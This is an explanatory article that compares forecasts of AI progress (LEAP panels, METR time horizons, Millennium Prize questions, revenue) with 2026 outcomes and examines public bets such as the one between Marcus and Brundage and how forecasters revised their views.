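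Questions about AI progress are less informative than they might seem. The institute's 2023 study of sceptics and concerned participants found that people who agree about what AI will be able to do can still disagree about the danger. The mix of questions also matters, because a forecaster who always expects continuity will build up a good record when most quantities change slowly. That record can't show whether she would foresee a sharp break, which is the main thing the two sides dispute.

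The lack of correlation doesn't prove that forecasting skill is useless for long-term questions, because a modest link would be easy to miss with only 38 results and small differences in accuracy. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters thought 1% likely and experts 9%.

### LEAP's forecasts a year later

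LEAP's forecasts date from mid-2025 onwards, when participants had seen much more of modern AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared some of these forecasts with events up to October 2026. Todd is a LEAP panelist and scored his own forecasts along with other people's.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Median expert: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
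| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work done with AI's help | Most panelists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

FrontierMath is the clearest case because panelists had disagreed about whether scores were about to rise more slowly or more quickly. They rose more quickly. According to Murphy and colleagues, only 23% of the experts had expected a score of at least 90% even by 2030.

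Todd gives two reasons for his own low forecasts. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one because he didn't know which would continue. He also misjudged what steady progress looks like on a test. If scores grow by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so anyone who expects the next step to add another two points will forecast far too low.

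Todd published a case for taking AGI by 2030 seriously in March 2025, and he chose which forecasts to score, so he isn't a neutral judge. But he also reports evidence for the other side. Most forecasters, including him, expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and he says they were right. His own forecast of AI companies' revenue may turn out too high. Forecasters who expected slower progress did badly on tests and sales, but so far they have been right that the wider economy would change slowly.

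Some bold forecasts also failed. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year, which *2025 in AI predictions* marks as "mostly false". Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, but none did. Todd writes that company leaders were a little too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18.

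### The Millennium Prize question

A year before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, the median LEAP expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. In November, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven problems, with Claude's help.

Other forecasts were lower still. Todd reports that a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of this kind. He himself had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027, because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and producing new insights. The mathematician on the LEAP panel who dismissed AI's Olympiad medals had reasoned similarly. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw the progress.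 Todd recalls that Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI hype, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

Whether the question should resolve as "yes" depends on its terms. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. This collaboration should still allow a "yes" if LEAP's panel of five mathematicians accepts the AI's assistance as substantial.

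OpenAI's decision about the prize money caused more confusion. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* quotes the company as saying that its proof settles statements C and D of the official problem, but that it does not intend to claim the prize. The article takes this as a sign that OpenAI doubted whether the proof met the formal criteria, because the fluid in it is subject to an outside force, but a company could have other reasons to leave $1 million unclaimed. The forecast no longer depends on whether OpenAI's proof meets the criteria, because Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge's November proof has no outside force and the Riemann hypothesis does not involve fluids.

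If the question follows the two-year wait in the prize rules, a proof from autumn 2026 would not count until autumn 2028, which is too late for the 2027 deadline but in time for 2030. A panelist who gave 3% for 2027 could then be technically right, even if he chose that number because he thought AI could not do the mathematics.

### The time horizon forecast

In its eighth wave, which opened on 20 April 2026, LEAP asked how long METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

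On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In 18 days, the published record had risen more than four fifths of the way to the experts' year-end forecast. Part of the surprise came from timing, since the model existed before METR published its result.

Models have probably passed the 3.4 hours since. Faisal reports that by November GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, but does not give the success rate. Earlier models' 80% horizons were roughly a tenth to a fifth of their 50% horizons. If the same is true of Astra, and its 50% horizon is a 40-hour week, its 80% horizon would be between four and eight hours. Todd had forecast six. Naam gives a much higher 26.7 hours for the leading model on 1 September, but he extrapolated it from a general index of AI capability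 in order to argue that such extrapolations mislead.

Experts may also have predicted too late a date for the next milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public 2037. Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings from May's figure, which would take about five months at the latest pace and ten months at the original one.

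Cotra, who works closely with the measure, made the same mistake. In January 2026 she forecast that the 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be more than about 40 hours. Less than two months later, she thought her forecast was much too conservative. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is a 50% horizon, the outcome is at the upper edge of her range.

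Such forecasts predict METR's published number, which could be a poor estimate of the underlying ability. If a systematic error has shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3, the size ErnestScribbler considered, the true value behind METR's 3 hours 6 minutes could be as low as about 80 minutes or as high as seven hours. But the same error would also have shifted the 1.5 hours that experts started from, so the doubling between the two figures is better supported than either figure alone.

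### How far people changed their minds

The eighth wave also repeated a question from the first, which shows how the same people responded to nine months of AI progress. Panelists placed AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast. Roughly 40 people (15%) became much more impressed with AI's prospects and raised their forecasts by more than a point, while roughly 29 (11%) became much less impressed and lowered theirs by more than a point. All of them could follow the same news between the two forecasts.

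Some of this movement is probably noise. People who answer a hard question twice often give different numbers without having learned anything, and those changes should go up about as often as down. The four-point difference between the share who raised their answers and the share who lowered them is therefore a better measure of the effect of new evidence than the 26% who moved. People who stayed within one point may also have changed their views, because one point on this scale separates electricity from agriculture.

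The averages show a small shift in one direction:

| Average expected level | Mid-2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which cut the gap between the two groups from 0.36 to 0.17. The level that superforecasters most often rated likeliest rose from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026. The two groups had been close to begin with, but they converged, unlike the sceptics and concerned participants in the 2023 study. The public hardly moved and ended up further from both groups.

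The survey closed on 11 May 2026, nine days before OpenAI announced the disproof of the unit distance conjecture and four months before the Navier–Stokes proof, so it can't show how much those results changed anyone's mind.

### Public bets

Two people who disagree can also agree in advance on what would prove one of them wrong, and bet money on it. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) mentions a bet he made with his friend Ryan Avent in 2010 about the future of autonomous vehicles. Lee won when the bet came due in March 2026, and the two discussed the result on his podcast.

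The best-known open bet is between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Their article, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, lists ten tasks. If AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

At those odds, Brundage needs a 10 in 11 chance of winning, or about 91%, to break even. Marcus should accept the bet if he thinks Brundage's chance is anything below that, so the terms are good evidence of Brundage's confidence but very little evidence of Marcus's. A later note in the announcement warns readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Each man has promised to donate his full stake whoever wins, so the bet decides only who picks the charity, and they mainly risk their reputations.

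The tasks vary greatly in difficulty. Four are things an ordinary adult might do, such as following the plot of a new film. Others include writing legal briefs without invented cases and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Three require AI to produce a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre discovery, with little or no human involvement. Brundage needs AI to complete eight tasks, so it must complete at least one of those three even if it completes all the others.

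The bet is still open. In January 2025, before the results of 2026, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. One task in the bet is to turn proofs written in ordinary mathematical language into a form that a computer can check. This now looks within reach, and AI systems have already done it for two proofs that earned Fields Medals. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the task, Marcus and Brundage clarified that the test should use 20 papers from different areas and that the AI has to get all 20 right. The papers should rely only on results that are in formal libraries or can be traced back to them with limited extra reading.

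The Nobel-calibre task will be harder to judge. It requires a "paradigm-shifting" scientific discovery, and experts already disagree about how original the October proofs were. Judges would also have to decide whether mathematics counts as science. Marcus and Brundage gave them broad discretion and as many months as they need, so the bet will have a winner, but the decisive vote could depend on the judges' taste.

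Exact numbers avoid that problem, but they can let a bettor win on the wording while being wrong about how good AI would become. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who expected slower progress than many others, offered an even-odds bet that no more than one of several events would happen by 1 January 2026. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists a score above 80% on *all* the tasks in MMLU as one of those events. A model that averaged 90% over the 57 subjects but scored 78% in one of them would not have met this condition.

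### What losers can still dispute

Fixing the terms of a bet settles who was right about a particular event, but it settles what the event shows only if both sides agreed on that too. Marcus and Brundage partly did this by stating that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general. They did not say what success on seven would show, so a narrow win for Marcus would still leave much disagreement about what the result meant.

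Someone whose prediction fails on one measure can also point to another. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update found continued rapid progress on tasks that a computer can check but weaker results on tasks that need judgment, such as scoring philosophical arguments, where models did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor said this didn't surprise him, which is a fair claim because he had argued in 2025 that benchmarks reveal little about messier work.

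How accurate *AI 2027* looks depends on the measure. In October 2026 Todd called the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts, because events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described, according to an estimate by the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario. The scenario underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year.

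Four weeks later, Ramez Naam judged the same scenario to be badly wrong. He calculated that, at 80% success, it implied time horizons 111 times as long as those on real tasks inside OpenAI (about 30 hours versus 16 minutes) and 114 times as long as those inside Google. His figures are rough, but the gap would still be large if the ratios were a quarter of the size.

Todd and Naam could both be right about what each of them checked, because customers may pay a great deal for help with short tasks while AI remains unreliable on long ones. Before betting on whether *AI 2027* was accurate, they would have had to agree on whether revenue or reliable work on long tasks was the better test.
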